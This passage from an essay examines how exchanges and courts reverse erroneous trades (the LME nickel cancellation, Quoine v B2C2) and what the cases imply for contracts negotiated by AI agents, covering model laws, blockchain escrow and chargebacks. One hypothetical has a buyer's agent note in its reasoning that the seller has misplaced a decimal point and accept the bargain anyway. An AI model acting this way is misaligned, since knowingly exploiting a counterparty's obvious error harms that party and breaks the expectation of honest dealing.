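Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 05:30. He could find no news to explain the rise, and by 05:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly. At 07:24 a colleague circulated a calculation based on a price of about $80,000. At that price, members would have to pay another $19.75 billion in margin by 09:00, and at least five would probably default. The LME stopped nickel trading at 08:15, and at 09:00 its executives met to decide what to do about the trades already made.

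| Option | The executives' view |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on their prices | Several members would default at once |
| Keep the trades and base margin on Monday's closing price | Members would owe only $570 million, but LME Clear would hold too little collateral |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | Traders would be stuck with prices they had never agreed to |
| Cancel the trades | Sellers would lose their profits, but the market could recover |

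The meeting lasted 52 minutes. At 12:05 the LME announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to Monday's close, the last point when he was sure it had been orderly.

The cancellation helped buyers who had paid the high prices and spared members with short positions a margin call they might not have met, but sellers lost out. In 2021 the hedge fund Elliott had bought options to buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. A trader with the right to buy at $25,000 who sold at $80,000 would have locked in a profit of $55,000 a tonne. Elliott put its lost profits at $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street put its own at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. The market stayed closed until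 16 March, by which time Tsingshan's banks had arranged to support the company.

The LME took away the whole gain on each sale it cancelled, whereas the exchanges that closed winning positions in October 2025 let traders keep the gains they had made by then.

### Why the sellers lost in court

The LME's rules let it cancel any trade where it considered this appropriate. European law, which Britain had kept, required exchanges to be able to cancel trades, but only in exceptional cases. Both sides accepted that this limit applied.

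Elliott argued that the LME should have heard from the sellers first and found out why the price had risen. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Hearing everyone could have taken until the next day, and LME Clear might have held too little collateral while members went on trading other metals. Chamberlain didn't need to know the cause, because an extreme price rise with no news to explain it was enough for him to call the market disorderly.

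Elliott mainly argued that the LME should have kept the trades and based margin on Monday's close of $48,078 a tonne. The judges replied that margin has to cover what the clearinghouse could lose. If a member with a short position defaulted and LME Clear had to buy nickel at $80,000 a tonne to replace it, margin based on Monday's close would leave almost $32,000 a tonne uncovered.

British law protects exchanges from paying damages for regulatory decisions unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights. Nobody alleged bad faith, so Elliott and Jane Street had to argue that the LME had violated their right to property. The settlement lag affected their claims differently. Jane Street had traded on the LME's electronic system, which turns a deal into a binding sale almost immediately. Elliott had dealt directly with other firms, and the clearing system had not finished matching the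 two sides' records when the LME cancelled the trades. The High Court held in 2023 that Jane Street had owned property and Elliott had not.

The Court of Appeal thought Elliott's position was as good as the other firm's, since matching was a routine step that nobody could refuse. But it still ruled against Elliott, because both firms' rights had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel. Lawful use of that power meant only that the rights "proved to be less valuable than Elliott had hoped".

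### Was the LME right to cancel?

The best argument for cancelling the trades is that letting them stand might have destroyed the market. If members with short positions had defaulted, LME Clear would have taken over those positions and eventually had to buy nickel to close them. That would have pushed the price up and caused more defaults. Chamberlain knew of only one member default since 2010, and of no occasion when several members had defaulted at once. The damage could also have spread to the LME's other metals, where the same members traded. Everyone who traded on the LME had also agreed to rules that allowed cancellation.

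The best argument against cancelling the trades is that a market is of little use if its trades stand only when the losers can afford them. Tobin and Desai (2023) reported in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* that Jane Street told Reuters that traders should have confidence "that trades entered in good faith are respected". A trader who sells nickel during a squeeze supplies what others badly need. If the exchange may cancel the sale, fewer traders will sell next time and the price will go even higher. Firms with large short positions also learn that the exchange may rescue them. The LME and LME Clear belong to the same group, which therefore had a stake in avoiding defaults. However, the court found that Chamberlain had acted for the market as a whole.

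Elliott's alternative also deserves more weight than the court gave it. During the week-long closure LME Clear did base margin on Monday's close, and members met the call on 8 March without defaulting. The judges considered this irrelevant because the disputed trades had been cancelled by then. But the cancellation left members' older short positions in place, and these would have caused the same shortfall if nickel had really been worth $80,000. LME Clear therefore relied on the morning's prices being wrong, or on the closure lasting long enough for the banks to rescue Tsingshan.

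The LME had also contributed to the disorder. Its trading system normally rejected any order outside set price bands until someone confirmed it was genuine. According to FOW (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that only fairly junior staff were on duty that night. They disabled the bands instead of alerting senior managers, and the price then rose faster than it otherwise could have. Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange* reports that the LME accepted this.

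The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the LME agreed to settle. The fine was less than 3% of what Elliott said it had lost, and none of it went to the sellers.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Unlike the LME, which had a rule allowing it to cancel trades, Quoine had promised users in its terms that once the exchange had filled an order, the action was "irreversible".

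On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the offers on its exchange. The program stopped making new offers for trades between the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin, and over the next six days the old ones ran out. With so few offers left, the exchange's software misvalued its customers' positions. It wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as people who might be unable to repay, so it began buying ether for them at the best price available.

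The best price came from the trading firm B2C2. Its program normally based its prices on other offers. If it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether, which its designer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen in advance. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, instead of about 12 at the market rate. One of the two customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoins in its account, but the exchange had no check to stop itself from selling about 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

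Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the notice was not part of the contract, and that the court couldn't add an unwritten right to cancel that contradicted the word "irreversible" in the contract.

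### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. These rules are hard to apply to trades made by programs, because nobody on either side knew about the trades until after they had happened.

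Four of the five judges decided that what matters is what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the programs made the contract. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from such mistakes. A programmer can therefore lose the contract by writing a program to exploit other people's errors, or by learning of an error later and leaving the program running to exploit it.

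Boonen had done neither. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority added that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. The contracts therefore stood, but B2C2 did not get its bitcoins back. Their price had risen so much that the trial judge thought ordering their return would be too harsh on Quoine, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

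Jonathan Mance dissented. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so it had recognised the error as soon as a person looked. Mance would have let a court undo a trade if a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could see it only as the result of a fundamental error, provided that undoing it did not harm anyone who had since relied on it. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority found this approach artificial. The parties had chosen to trade without a final human check, and they could have bargained for a right to review the results.

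Mance's rule gives the fairer result when a price is wrong by a factor of 250. It is harder to apply when a price is 30% too high, which might be an error, a bad bargain or a sudden change in the market. The majority's rule is more predictable, but it lets a firm keep what it immediately recognises as a windfall.

The majority's rule also fits language models poorly. The judges were dealing with deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so they could trace the price back to a decision by Boonen. Nobody decides in advance what a language model will offer. Suppose S means to charge 80 for its analysis but offers it for 0.80. B's agent notes in its reasoning that S has probably misplaced the decimal point, and accepts anyway. The model's developer knew nothing about S, and B's operator may have been asleep. B can keep the bargain if only human knowledge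 counts, but the contract is void if the agent's reasoning counts as its operator's knowledge. Under Mance's test, a court would only need to ask whether the error was obvious.

If an operator can lose a profitable contract because of its agent's notes, it has a reason to keep fewer notes. An objective test like Mance's doesn't create that incentive.

### Who has to keep an agent's promise?

The Singapore judges had no doubt that programs could make binding contracts for the people who used them. They relied on a 2007 English case about software that sold insurance policies automatically. The insurers had to honour policies they did not yet know existed.

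The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took the same approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on whom to hold responsible for an automated system's actions. If they don't, the person who uses the system to take those actions is responsible. In the running example, B's operator would owe S the 80.

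Under the Model Law, a party also can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This rule would probably let S escape the sale at 0.80, and it is closer to Mance's view than to the majority's. But it would not help B's operator merely because B had agreed to a bad price, since S would have no reason to think the price was an accident.

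National laws are consistent with this. Since 2000, American federal law has recognised contracts made by "electronic agents", as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that they could not have foreseen the harm.

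An operator might also object that its agent disobeyed instructions. Suppose B's operator told B to spend no more than 50. S could not see that limit, so the operator would have a weak case for refusing to pay 80. If B had shown S the limit during the negotiation, the operator's case would be much stronger. Operators that want their limits to bind other parties should therefore publish them or build them into the payment account.

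### Do agents need a blockchain because nobody can sue them?

*The Agent Economy* acknowledges that today's agents depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys, and S can sue that human or their firm. The paper's argument that a smart contract has to be the agreement, the escrow agent and the court all at once, because nobody can sue an agent, therefore misdescribes the law for most agents.

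The argument is much stronger in practice. Suppose it costs S 500 to bring a claim and S wins nine times out of ten. If S can't recover its costs, suing makes sense only for debts above about 556, well over the 80 at stake here. If B's operator is anonymous, abroad or bankrupt, S might not recover even a much larger debt. A program that already holds the 80 avoids these problems, which is a good reason to use escrow for small deals between strangers.

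*The Agent Economy*, by Minghui Xu, goes further and proposes giving agents identities and wallets that are independent of any human operator. There would then be nobody to sue, but only because the designers had chosen to remove the operator. In the paper's example, a seller proves that it has completed a computation and the contract pays automatically. But if B pays for an analysis this way and later finds invented figures in it, the money has gone, and B needs an operator to recover it from.

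Courts can also correct a program's mistakes, even on a blockchain. If B2C2's trades had settled irreversibly on one, a judge who agreed with Mance could still have ordered B2C2 to send the bitcoins back. The order would work only if the judge knew who controlled B2C2's account and had power over them.

Blockchain transactions can sometimes be undone too. In 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, and took ether worth about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Like the LME, they put preventing a disaster ahead of the rules. No single company made the decision, but an agent that had lawfully profited from the flaw would have had no court within the system to appeal to. People who lose small amounts can't expect the same help, because thousands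 of users won't change their software over a debt of 80.

### Payments that the buyer can take back

Card payments work the other way round. If a buyer tells its bank that it did not authorize a payment or that the goods never arrived, the bank can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller's bank and usually from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery, and the card network settles cases that the banks can't. Buyers often have about 120 days to complain, so S might get its 80 on Thursday and lose it months later.

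Unlike x402, a reversible payment protects a buyer if the seller takes the money and sends nothing. It also helps when a thief has taken over B's account. But B can also reverse payment for good work by falsely claiming that it never arrived. S then has to rely on B's honesty, as with a bare promise, and should accept a reversible payment only if the chance of an unfair chargeback is below a quarter.

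Honest buyers pay for dishonest chargebacks through higher prices. If a share *c* of the buyers who got good work take their money back, a seller that needs 80 per job on average has to charge 80/(1 − *c*). If an honest buyer receives nothing in a share *e* of its purchases and gets its money back each time, it pays 80(1 − *e*)/(1 − *c*) on average, which is below 80 only if *c* is smaller than *e*.

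| Failed deliveries (*e*) | Unfair chargebacks (*c*) | Price | Honest buyer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 80.81 | 79.19 |
| 2% | 5% | 84.21 | 82.53 |

With final payments, the buyer would pay 80 in both cases and bear the losses from failures itself. Chargebacks are therefore worth having, on average, when they correct more failures than they cause. The calculation leaves out the cost of handling disputes, which can be many dollars each and makes chargebacks impractical for a one-cent lookup. It also assumes the number of failures is fixed, although sellers may cheat less if buyers can take their money back.

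Agents could make unfair chargebacks more common. Disputing a purchase takes a person time, but an operator could instruct its agent to dispute every purchase and keep whatever the banks return. Banks can respond by refusing customers who complain too often, which is easier for them than for a blockchain because they know who their customers are.

Chargebacks may not help an operator whose own agent made the mistake. If the operator gave the agent its card and the agent bought the wrong data set, the seller did nothing wrong. The operator would also struggle to call the purchase unauthorized, because it had authorized the agent to buy things.

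### Stopping errors before they become contracts

Refusing a bad trade is easier than reversing it, because nobody has yet acquired a right to the proceeds. Quoine's exchange could have rejected an order to sell 3,000 bitcoins from an account that held 13.5. It could also have paused any trade at more than, say, twice the last price until a person confirmed it. The LME had a check of this kind, but its staff could switch it off on their own. For trades between agents, changing such a limit should require approval from someone senior who is on duty at the time.

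Some errors will still get through, so S and B can also agree in advance on a narrow right to reverse. For example, either side could cancel within a day if the price was more than ten times the market rate, with the decision left to someone who gains nothing from it. Neither exchange met that last condition. Quoine had lent the two customers their ether and would have lost money if they could not pay for the trades. The LME had the same owner as the clearinghouse, which was exposed to its members' defaults.

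The longer this right lasts, the more errors it will catch, but the longer the recipient has to wait before it can safely spend the money. A day would have been long enough for Quoine, which noticed the trades the next morning. A day's wait matters little for an analysis that takes hours, but it is too long for a token that S wants to resell within a minute. If S resells the token anyway and the first sale is then reversed, S has to buy a replacement at the market price.
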